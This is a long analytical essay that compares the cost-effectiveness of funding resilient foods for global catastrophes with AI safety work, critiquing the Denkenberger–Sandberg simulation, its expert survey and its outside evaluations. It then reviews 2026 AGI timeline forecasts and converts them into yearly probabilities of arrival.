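The AI side of the simulation covers a century, while the food programme helps for 20 or 75 years. Denkenberger and colleagues explain the difference by saying that AGI would end the need for food preparation and that a research career has benefits further into the future. They think the difference probably biases the comparison against food.

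### The results

The table compares food spending with the next dollar spent on AI safety. Each ratio is the mean benefit per dollar for food divided by the mean benefit per dollar for AI safety. The confidence figure is the share of runs in which food did better.

| Money for resilient foods | S model: ratio | S model: confidence | E model: ratio | E model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
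| Average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

Denkenberger and colleagues reported slightly higher confidence in their 2021 preprint, at 86% and 95% for the 100 millionth dollar. The figures above match the published version. For the last dollar in the E model, the paper's text gives a ratio of 3, but its results table gives 4. Sandberg's programme costs only about $40 million on average, so his "100 millionth dollar" is closer to the 40 millionth.

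The rows follow from each other if returns are logarithmic, which makes the next dollar worth a little over 20 times the average dollar in a $100 million programme and about 11 times in a $40 million one. The 400 and the 100 are therefore high mostly because hardly anyone has funded this work. The middle row is more useful to a donor who doesn't believe that returns are logarithmic at such low spending.

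The E model has lower ratios but higher confidence because Sandberg's ranges are narrower. In the S model, the 95th percentile for food is 1,000 times the 5th, compared with about 30 times in the E model and 500 times for AI safety. The S model's mean depends heavily on a few runs in which food does an enormous amount of good. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore think the confidence figures are more reliable than the ratios.

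But a donor who wants to do the most good in expectation needs the ratio, because the confidence figure doesn't measure how much better one cause is than the other. The two measures can favor different causes. In the electricity study, with Sandberg's inputs, preparing for a loss of electricity beat AI safety in 76% of runs, but its mean benefit was only a fifth as large because AI safety was sometimes better by a huge margin in the other 24%.

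The 98% confidence covers only uncertainty about the inputs and assumes that the model's structure is correct, so it isn't the probability that the conclusion is right. Denkenberger and colleagues say their own confidence is significantly lower, because nobody knows how to predict the effects of a famine or a research grant on civilisation over the very long run.

They also estimated the benefit to people alive today. Assuming an AI catastrophe would kill 9 billion people, saving one expected life through AI safety costs $16 to $12,000. Preparing for 10% harvest losses alone costs $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved, based on the 2016 study's estimate that such a loss could kill about 500 million people. The ranges overlap, but they suggest that food could also be the better choice for someone who gives no weight to future generations. An AI catastrophe would kill more people, but far less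 has already been spent on food preparation, so additional money can achieve more there.

### The published ratios don't fit the published ranges

Besides the ratios, the paper gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the benefit per dollar. These allow a check. If a quantity is log-normal with 5th percentile *a* and 95th percentile *b*, then

median = √(*ab*)

σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

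For food in the S model, *a* is 2 × 10^(−12) and *b* is 2 × 10^(−9). The median is 6.3 × 10^(−11) and σ is 2.1. The mean is 5.7 × 10^(−10), nine times the median. The table converts this and the other results into dollars per one-in-a-million reduction.

| | AI safety | Food, S model | Food, E model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 95th percentile of benefit | $50 million to $100,000 | $500,000 to $500 | $33,000 to $1,300 |
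| Mean benefit, from the percentiles | $380,000 | $1,800 | $3,900 |
| Mean benefit, worked out by hand | $570,000 | $2,100 | $7,500 |

Based on the published percentiles, the average dollar spent on resilient foods is about 210 times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety in the S model and about 100 times in the E model. The calculation by hand gives 270 and 75, but the paper reports 20 and 10. Rounding in the percentiles could lower the 210 and 100, but only to about 90 and 50. The same log-normal curves fit the six confidence figures much better, reproducing all of them to within about five percentage points.

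The mean for AI safety therefore seems to have been about ten times too high when Denkenberger and colleagues calculated the ratios. The electricity study has the same gap. Its percentiles imply average ratios of about 1,000 and 1.6, but it reports 100 and 0.2. Both studies use almost the same AI model, which suggests that the problem is in that model. If so, preparing for a loss of electricity may have had the higher mean on Sandberg's inputs after all.

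The way the simulation models the number of safety researchers may explain why its percentiles look sensible and its means don't. Denkenberger and colleagues gave that number a normal distribution with 5% of values below 90 and 5% above 1,000, which puts about 2.4% below zero. The model divides by the number of researchers, so an extra researcher looks 100 times as valuable in a run with 5 researchers as in a run with 500. In a run with minus 5, an extra researcher looks just as harmful. The mean of one over a normally distributed number doesn't settle on any value as the number of runs grows, because it depends on how close to zero a few draws happen to fall. The percentiles hardly move because so few runs are affected.

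It may not be the whole explanation. With 32,000 evenly spread draws, a tenfold error would also require bad luck in the other inputs, and the same error in two studies would require even more bad luck. The software may also have cut the curve off at zero, although the paper doesn't mention this. Checking would require the model, which Denkenberger and colleagues offer to send on request.

If this is an error, it understates the paper's case for food. Calculated from the percentiles, the ratio for the last dollar would be about 46 rather than 6 in the S model, and about 26 rather than 4 in the E model. These higher ratios strengthen the case for food only if the inputs are right.

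### What it takes to reverse the ranking

Denkenberger and colleagues tested their result by moving food inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges, one after another, until the next dollar did more good in AI safety. The S model needed three changes:

- a yearly chance of nuclear war of 0.0048%
- a loss of only 0.005% of humanity's potential from a 10% harvest loss
- a food programme that averts only 3% of the loss from a nuclear war

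These changes lower the yearly benefit of preparation by a factor of about 1,800, from 0.19% to about 0.0001%. The ratio then falls from 400 to 0.22, which matches the figure they report. The second change uses a value below the 5th percentile in their table of inputs (0.03%), but using 0.03% would still reverse the result, with a ratio of about 0.7.

The E model needed five changes, including a cost of $100 million and a useful period of 30 years, which together lowered its ratio from 100 to 0.44. More inputs had to change because Sandberg's ranges are narrower, so moving any one input to the end of its range has less effect.

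The paper concludes that, within the model's assumptions, the case for funding resilient foods now is robust. If the inputs are unrelated, three of them would all land in their worst 5% only about once in 8,000 runs. But people's views on these inputs are probably related, because someone who thinks civilisation recovers well from disasters will choose low numbers for several of them. Sandberg seems to be an example, since his mean for the damage from a 10% harvest loss is 0.03%, the same as the S model's pessimistic end.

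The test also uses the next dollar, where food has its biggest lead, and the paper has no equivalent test for the last dollar of the programme. At the reported ratio of 4, one change to the E model would reverse the ranking. Lowering the yearly chance of nuclear war to 0.018% makes food preparation about 21 times less valuable, and the ratio falls to 0.2. In the S model, combining a useful period of 5 years with a cost of $190 million would also reverse the ranking, lowering the ratio from 6 to about 0.6. An earlier AGI would also shorten the useful period. If the true ratios are about ten times higher, as the percentiles suggest, food would stay ahead after these changes, though only narrowly in the E model.

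Denkenberger and colleagues did not vary the AI inputs, which is the bigger gap in their testing. They reasoned that the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already considered the uncertainty in that part of the model. But they had changed several of those inputs, and the comparison depends on the AI side as much as on the food side. If doubling all safety work would avert 10% of the bad scenarios and a research career costs $3 million, the cost-effectiveness of AI safety rises almost sevenfold, enough to reverse both of the reported ratios for the last dollar. Both numbers are at the ends of the paper's own ranges.

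With the higher ratios from the percentiles, the same two changes aren't enough. The E model would also need the number of researchers to fall to 90, and the S model would need each new researcher to bring in a total of five as well. The next dollar spent on food is harder to beat. Setting every AI input to the most favourable end of its range makes AI safety roughly 310 times as cost-effective as before, which would overcome the 100-fold lead for food reported by the E model but not the S model's 400-fold lead.

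### Two risks in separate worlds

The simulation treats the two risks as independent. Denkenberger and colleagues compare this to studying two separate universes, one with a sun-blocking catastrophe and one with an AGI catastrophe. But a nuclear war could delay AGI for a long time or prevent it entirely, which would change the value of safety research done beforehand. They left out such links because of the difficulty of modeling them.

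Some of the links probably have small effects, given the paper's numbers. For instance, survivors of a nuclear winter would still have to survive AGI, but an AGI risk of 5.5% lowers the value of food preparation by only about a twentieth.

Treating the two sides separately also let them rest on incompatible views of the future. In the S model, nuclear war and harvest losses together destroy an expected 0.64% of humanity's potential each year:

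(0.6% × 42%) + (3% × 13%) ≈ 0.64%

If that continued for a century, humanity would lose almost half of its potential. Yet on the AI side of the comparison, the total existential risk from all causes over the same century is 16%, or only about 12% without AGI. That 12% includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and everything else.

Different definitions could explain part of the difference, since the food side counts partial losses and an estimate of existential risk may not, but it is still hard to believe both numbers. Reducing the food losses to fit within the 12% makes preparation about five times less valuable and lowers the reported ratio of 6 for the last dollar to just over 1. Raising total existential risk to fit the food losses would also narrow food's lead. If AGI keeps its 26% share, the risk from AGI rises too, and safety research becomes about 2.5 times as valuable.

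The E model avoids this problem because Sandberg's inputs imply that these catastrophes would destroy about 3.5% of humanity's potential in a century, well within the 12%. His figures are therefore a better basis for comparing the two causes, even though they put the annual benefit of food preparation at only about a twenty-seventh of the S model's. They also depend more on the preparations staying useful for a long time, because most of the 75 years in his average would have to pass without AGI.

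## Where the simulation's inputs came from and how outsiders judged it

The S and E models differ mainly in inputs that nobody can measure, such as how much of humanity's future a nuclear war would destroy. The S model takes these inputs from a survey that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risks. Eight answered. Four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, and two co-wrote the paper that used the results.

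### The survey

The survey had three questions about full-scale nuclear war and three about a sudden 10% loss of world harvests. The first asked people to estimate "the reduction in the potential of humanity from full-scale nuclear war". Another asked for "the additional percent mitigation of far future impact" from spending about $100 million on the foods. The rest covered harvest losses in the same way and asked how much ALLFED's work had already helped.

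Denkenberger and colleagues accept that this wording could bias the answers. "Reduction" implies that a war makes the long-term future worse, and "mitigation" implies that the foods help. Four of the six questions also named ALLFED, so respondents could easily guess the survey's purpose. The survey opened with a list of ways a catastrophe could damage the future, from extinction to worse values in AGI, which may have raised the estimates further.

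They still think the survey improved the model, because it added more points of view and people's biases would partly cancel out. But biases cancel out only if they point in different directions. They say ALLFED members would tend to overestimate both the damage from a nuclear war and the help from resilient foods, and the model multiplies those two inputs.

In each run, the simulation picks one of the eight answers to each question at random, so each respondent's answer makes up about an eighth of the draws. The S model's range of 1% to 90% for the potential lost in a nuclear war therefore probably runs from the lowest answer to the highest. For a 10% harvest loss, the highest answer was apparently 40%, which contributes 5 of the 13 percentage points in the mean. The other seven answers average about 9%.

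For a full-scale nuclear war, Sandberg's mean for the E model is 7%, compared with 42% in the survey. For a 10% harvest loss, it is 0.03%, compared with 13%. In support of the survey, Denkenberger and colleagues cite the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which estimated 30% for nuclear war and about 20% for slow but extreme climate change.

The 13% is hard to believe. One reason they give is that a food shock could cause instability and then a full-scale nuclear war. If that were the only route, a 10% harvest loss would need a 31% chance of leading to such a war (13/42). In the S model, these losses happen in 3% of years, so they would cause a nuclear war in about 0.9% of years. That is more than the model's 0.6% for nuclear war, although that figure only covers wars that start by mistake. Other kinds of lasting damage would have to explain much of the 13%. One of the survey's examples was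 the eruption behind the "year without a summer" in 1816, which did no obvious lasting damage to civilisation, though nobody had nuclear weapons then.

It is harder to choose between 42% and 7% for nuclear war, because there has never been a comparable event.

### The Unjournal evaluations

In 2023 the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the paper. Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, gave it 40 out of 100 overall. Anca Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty, gave it 80, and the political scientist Scott Janzwood gave it 65.

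In *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, Bates (2023) objected most that the paper compares food preparation with AI safety but not with doing nothing. A high ratio of food preparation's cost-effectiveness to AI safety's could mean that food preparation is very good, or only that the AI model makes safety work look poor. Even if both did harm, the paper could still rank food preparation first. Bates wanted evidence that the AI model's results were close to the beliefs that lead funders to spend so much on AI safety.

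Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"*, replied that they chose AI safety as a benchmark because many people consider AGI the greatest existential risk. They wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take it away from AI safety. They also offered another benchmark, an estimate that the last dollar Open Philanthropy would spend reduces existential risk at a cost of $200 trillion per "world saved", or $200 million per one-in-a-million reduction. They calculated that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as that spending.

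This calculation contains a slip, since the quoted benefit per dollar would make the ratio about 40,000. The paper's percentiles give about 13,000 for the S model and 31,000 for the E model. Food far exceeds the benchmark on all of these figures, but AI safety also exceeds it, by a factor of about 90 on the paper's estimate. The benchmark supports funding both causes, so it can't show which is better. It also doesn't show that AI funders would accept the AI model.

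Denkenberger and colleagues expect resilient foods to help poor people when a 10% harvest loss pushes up food prices. Bates pointed out that anyone who could make food for less than the going price would earn large profits then, so companies might develop these foods without donations. Denkenberger and colleagues did not answer this in their reply, though they had argued in the paper that companies already making sugar from plant fibre or protein from gas don't focus on global catastrophes. Companies might also doubt that governments would let them charge high prices during a famine. Even so, some of the benefit credited to donors would probably have happened without them.

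Bates also questioned whether it makes sense to value the next dollar separately. The survey asked about a whole $100 million programme. If the foods only become usable once the full programme is complete, the first dollar achieves nothing by itself. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that early research and planning cost little and raise the chance of success, and that a year of such work had helped them choose the most promising foods. Their reply is a good reason to expect some benefit from early spending, but it isn't evidence for a logarithmic curve.

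Bates thought the cost estimate was far too low and found it absurd that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. (The S model's means are $80 million and 30%.) The estimate seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and to assume that supply chains would survive. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that the cost was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate, but gave no new figure. They added that preparatory work would probably make feeding people after a disaster much cheaper than relying on stored food. If the programme costs twice as much, the reported average ratios fall from 20 and 10 to 10 and 5.

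Bates suggested rerunning the model without the survey answers from the authors and other people at ALLFED. This should be easy because one version of the model includes the individual answers, but neither the paper nor the reply reports such a test. Bates also described the E model as "effectively just another survey with an n of 1", whose only respondent was an author. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that this author, Sandberg, had not seen the S model's inputs. That makes the E model a more useful check, though he may have known roughly what his co-authors thought.

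Bates also criticised the lack of a discount for costs and benefits in the distant future. Denkenberger and colleagues called this a subject for future work. The omission probably affects the ranking less than the absolute figures, since a discount would reduce the value of the long-term future for both causes.

Bates concluded that the paper by itself didn't give funders enough reason to move money from AI safety to resilient foods. That fits with the authors' stated aim of raising new money, but in 2022 they went further and concluded that food should get more money than AI safety in the near term.

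Hanea thought the paper was clear and discussed uncertainty well, but noted that the researchers hadn't tested other ways of structuring the model. She also asked whether some hidden factor might affect both risks. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that one might, adding that militaries might put AI into nuclear command systems and that a war might destroy the factories that make AI chips. Hanea also wanted them to publish both models, and they replied with links to public versions.

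Janzwood (2023) disclosed in *Evaluation 3 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* that Sandberg was a friend and had served on his dissertation committee. He didn't consider himself qualified to judge the methods. He worried mainly that a policymaker could mistake "84% confidence" for a result from experiments or historical records, when it came from a model that combined expert opinions. He suggested adding verbal ratings such as "high confidence". Denkenberger and colleagues didn't reply to him separately, but they had told Bates that they could have presented the results more simply.

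None of the three evaluators mentioned the mismatch between the paper's ratios and its percentiles. Bates complained that the paper had no simple table of average costs and benefits, which would have made the mismatch much easier to see.

### Other estimates in the same unit

Two other sources give figures in directly comparable units. One is Marie Buhl's evaluation of food pilots for Rethink Priorities. The other is a website that ranks philanthropists by how much good their donations do, which its creator describes in *Introducing Impact List* (2026). Language models produced most of the site's cost-effectiveness estimates, largely by combining existing research, and its creator reviewed some of them.

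| Estimate | Dollars per one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, S model | $16,000 |
| Resilient foods, E model | $6,500 |
| AI safety, same simulation | $2.2 million |
| Food pilots, Buhl | $2.6 million (70% interval: $22,000 to $27 million) |
| Buhl's funding bar | $5 million (stricter version: $1 million) |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar, as cited in the authors' reply | $200 million |
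| AI safety, Impact List | $1.2 million |
| Resilient-food organisation, Impact List | about $8 million |
| Wider resilience work, Impact List | about $16 million |

The first three figures are medians calculated from the published percentiles. They are higher than the costs in the previous section because those were based on the mean benefit. Denkenberger gives the median for AI safety as $2.5 million.

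By the simulation's medians, resilient foods are about 140 times as cost-effective as AI safety in the S model and almost 350 times in the E model. With Buhl's figure for food pilots instead, AI safety is very slightly ahead. The Impact List figure for AI safety is close to the simulation's, which partly addresses Bates's worry that the AI model might be unusually unfavourable to safety work. However, the cost was only $27,000 with Cook and Corlouer's inputs.

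### Why Buhl's estimate is so different

Buhl put the chance of a major nuclear war this century at 5% to 26%, and the chance that such a war would cause a nuclear winter at about 11%. She estimated the total existential risk from nuclear war this century at about 0.18%. She guessed that a series of pilots would remove 5% to 30% of the risk if it left governments or philanthropists with strong plans. She gave the pilots a 15% to 60% chance of achieving that, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million.

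With the midpoints of her ranges, the reduction in risk is

0.18% × 17.5% × 37.5% ≈ 0.012%

or about 118 in a million. At a cost of $55 million, each one-in-a-million reduction costs about $470,000, which is much less than her $2.6 million. The likely reason is that her model divides cost by benefit in each run and then averages the results. Runs in which the pilots achieve almost nothing then give enormous costs. This would also explain why her answer changed so much each time she reran the model and was sometimes negative. She took the median of 11 results to deal with this.

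The lower figure still gives food little advantage, because AI safety cost $380,000 to $570,000 in the 2022 simulation when calculated from the mean benefit. The two causes are therefore about equally cost-effective on either basis.

On the same midpoints, Buhl's inputs imply that nuclear war would destroy about 0.18% of humanity's potential over 75 years. Sandberg's means imply about 2.6%, roughly 15 times as much. He also expects preparation to avert 20% of the loss, three times the 6.6% that Buhl's midpoints give, and his programme is slightly cheaper. Together, these differences make food preparation about 60 times as cost-effective on his inputs as on hers.

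Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a nuclear war would do to the long-term future. Buhl thinks a full-scale war has a 0.12% to 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, while the estimates of long-term potential lost range from 5% to 10% for Sandberg and from 1% to 90% for the survey. Some of this gap may come from different definitions, since the simulation counts partial losses and Buhl's estimate doesn't. She also suspects she thought mainly about food shortages, while the survey respondents considered all the effects of a war. A commenter on her post suggested that people with higher estimates may be thinking of a later AGI locking in the worse values that a war leaves behind.

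Her estimate deserves only modest weight. She describes herself as a junior generalist who spent about ten hours on the first draft and another five to ten revising it after comments from ALLFED. She thought the pilots were probably worth doing but gave them about a 10% chance of being among the ten best projects on her team's list. In an equally rough estimate, a project to develop better protective equipment for pandemics looked about ten times as cost-effective.

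In the 2026 discussion of Impact List, Denkenberger replied that the next dollar should do more good than Buhl's estimate implies, because resilient foods have received so little money. Her estimate is an average over a series of pilots, and ALLFED now concentrates on the cheaper ones, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. He thinks these would have a similar impact.

He is right that the next dollar should beat the average if returns are logarithmic. If the field has already spent $5 million and the pilots would cost $55 million more, the next dollar is worth about 4.4 times the average, and the $2.6 million falls to about $600,000. Food preparation would then be roughly four times as cost-effective as the simulation's median for AI safety, which is a real advantage but much smaller than 140 or 350 times. Funders are also using up the field's early bargains. Buhl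 mentions a grant of about $3 million from Open Philanthropy to a team at Penn State University, which exceeds the paper's estimate of all direct spending on resilient foods before 2022.

### How independent the other estimates are

The Impact List figures for resilience work start from Buhl's estimate, so they aren't separate evidence against food preparedness. In the language models' calculations, a marginal donation to a resilient-food organisation is assumed to do a third as much good per dollar as her pilots, which raises her $2.6 million estimate to about $8 million. Other strong resilience work is assumed to do half as much good per dollar as that donation, which gives about $16 million.

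Denkenberger objects to both adjustments. He points out that the models discounted everything except policy work for lack of evidence when estimating lives saved this century, but discounted everything except pilots when estimating long-term effects. He would give all of ALLFED's work about the same cost-effectiveness, since ALLFED tries to balance its spending between projects so that the next dollar does equal good in each. The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the $16 million figure, but ALLFED's intention to balance its spending doesn't show that it has succeeded. Even without either adjustment, the site's figure of $1.2 million for AI safety is still better than Buhl's $2.6 million. Denkenberger nevertheless thinks food's lead over AI safety has hardly changed since 2021.

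The researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed ALLFED about five years ago in his *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. He strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates, including those for the chance of cost overruns and the impact of its work if governments used it, but thought the case for an organisation in this area was "relatively solid". According to Denkenberger, Sempere recently said that he respects ALLFED more now.

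In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), Sempere also reviews ways to decide how much a reduction in existential risk should cost. He doesn't really recommend using other funders' bars, and gives only a "maybe" to direct estimates of the reduction in risk. He prefers sanity checks and estimates of intermediate outputs. For resilient foods, a useful intermediate output might be how many weeks a paper mill needs to start making edible sugar. Pilots could measure that, but not the share of humanity's future that a nuclear war would destroy.

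### Lives saved in the present generation

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) avoided some of this difficulty by estimating nearer-term benefits. In *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, CEARCH estimates that the most promising option, persuading governments to prepare, is about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity that GiveWell recommends. Denkenberger converts this to about $170 per life saved, using $5,000 per life for GiveWell's charities. GiveWell lists some of them at $4,000, which would lower the estimate to about $130.

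The $170 per life is within Denkenberger and colleagues' range of $0.20 to $400 for 10% harvest losses, but well above the range's geometric mean of about $9. It is also close to Impact List's $137 per life for AI safety over the next century. However, Impact List counts 80 healthy years as one life, while Denkenberger thinks GiveWell counts 30 to 37 for each death averted. Using 80 years for both raises the $170 to between $360 and $450, so AI safety would save lives at about a third of that cost.

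ALLFED thinks CEARCH underestimates the benefits. In a comment on the report, it gave nuclear war a higher probability and expected more detonations if one happened, which would make a severe nuclear winter more likely. Denkenberger also notes that CEARCH found the risk from volcanoes to be much larger than the risk from nuclear war, while most people who study these risks believe the reverse. If these criticisms are right, preparation would save lives more cheaply than $170 each, but the risk of nuclear war would have to be much higher for the figure to reach $9.

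These low costs also depend on how much other donors have already given. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimated that spending on AI safety would generally save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities only for the first $3 billion or so, and spending on resilient foods only for the first few hundred million dollars.

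## Current forecasts of AI arrival and current spending on safety

A donor comparing the two causes in late 2026 needs to estimate when AGI will arrive and how much safety work people will have done by then. Forecasts now range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. AI safety has gained a lot of people and money since 2022, but people disagree about how much of the work inside AI companies counts as safety work.

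### Forecasts of arrival within a few years

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, tracks several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
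- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is the closest of the three to AGI.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the group reported that its forecasts had become slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, a more cautious member, gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

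A simple version of the August model shows where such dates come from. In it, AI speeds up coding by a factor *u*, and *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals until *u* is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median inputs are *u* = 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and *u* = 20 for an Automated Coder. So *u* − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If *u* is only 1.2 today, the wait is 33 months. A speed-up of 1.2 is the top of the range in a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, though METR thought the study's results were too low.

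A later METR report, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic, changed these forecasts abruptly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one year, and that AI now accounted for most of the acceleration. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

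Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, restricted to runs that match METR's finding, gives a median of February 2027. Most of the methods depend on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. They also say that they wrote quickly, may have made modelling errors and couldn't firmly establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

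METR's estimate also has limits. It covers well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress, but wasn't confident about this. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

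Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls the prediction imprecise and unlikely to come true. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, which is a goal rather than a forecast.

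The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, which makes the prediction hard to score. It is also hard to use in a model. Benaich judged that two of his ten predictions from the previous year were right, five partly right and three wrong.

### Later forecasts

Metaculus asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. One condition is that the system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and ask hard questions to expose it as a machine. (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces this part of the rules.)

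In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It moved to July 2032 by August and June 2033 by October, a delay of just over three years. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki. All these figures predate METR's findings about Anthropic.

The October 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. The second date is much later than the October 2036 quoted earlier but still within twenty years, so *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) in Cotton-Barratt's formula remains about 3 or more.

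In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

The experts' median forecast is 2050, using this definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, they give it a 75% chance of arriving by 2065. The median among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, is 2047. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts' average forecast of AI's effect by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

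### Why the forecasts differ by decades

Different definitions explain much of the gap. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was May 2027, about five years earlier than the website's median for the first general AI system. In the 2024 survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years. The AI Futures Project's milestones can be reached inside a company before anyone else has access to the system, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial product at a reasonable price.

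The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies will go as fast as is technically feasible, which may not happen. Amodei has called for AI companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, although President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that date, its overall chance of arriving before 2028 is 35%.

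The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, by contrast, would be later if it included the 20% chance that the panel won't recognise AGI before 2100. The overall median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2058.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from experts disagreeing with each other, and the other half from experts being unsure of their own answers. The panel's AGI survey took place six months before the METR report, so some members may have changed their minds since.

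Recent results support the people who expected faster progress. In spring 2026 the panel's experts forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18. If that pattern held for OpenAI's AI researcher, a goal it announced in October 2025, the researcher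 would arrive between March 2028 and early 2033. But the pattern comes from a short period and may not hold for goals several years away. Fast progress on benchmarks also doesn't show how soon AI could do every job at a reasonable cost. Such progress is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but not enough to settle on 2027.

### From a median to a yearly chance

Simple models of spending need a yearly chance of arrival instead of a median date. If AGI arrives at a constant rate *h*, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). This falls to one half when

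*t* = ln 2 / *h* ≈ 0.693 / *h*

so dividing 0.693 by the number of years to the median gives *h*. The chance in any single year is 1 − e^(−*h*), which is almost the same as *h* when *h* is small. A median five years away gives a yearly chance of about 13%, and a median 25 years away gives about 2.7%. The table does this for the main forecasts, counting from November 2026.

| Forecast | Event and condition | Date | Constant yearly chance |
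|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if nobody deliberately slows progress | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | First general AI system | Median September 2032 | 11% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | Median 2047 | 3.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | Median 2050 | 2.8% |
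| Same experts | Same event, without the condition | Median about 2058 | 2.2% |

Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI overstates how likely the experts think it is in the next few years. At 2.8% a year, the chance that AGI has arrived would reach 25% by 2036 and 75% by 2075, whereas the experts give 2039 and 2065. Their answers imply that the yearly chance, provided AGI hasn't already arrived, averages 2.2% until 2039, 3.6% from then until 2050, and 4.5% from 2050 to 2065.

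On Metaculus, the forecast yearly chance of AGI arriving falls over time. The October 2025 quartiles imply about 9% a year at first, then 8% until the median and 6% after it. This decline makes sense if a long wait would be evidence that AGI is harder to build than people thought.

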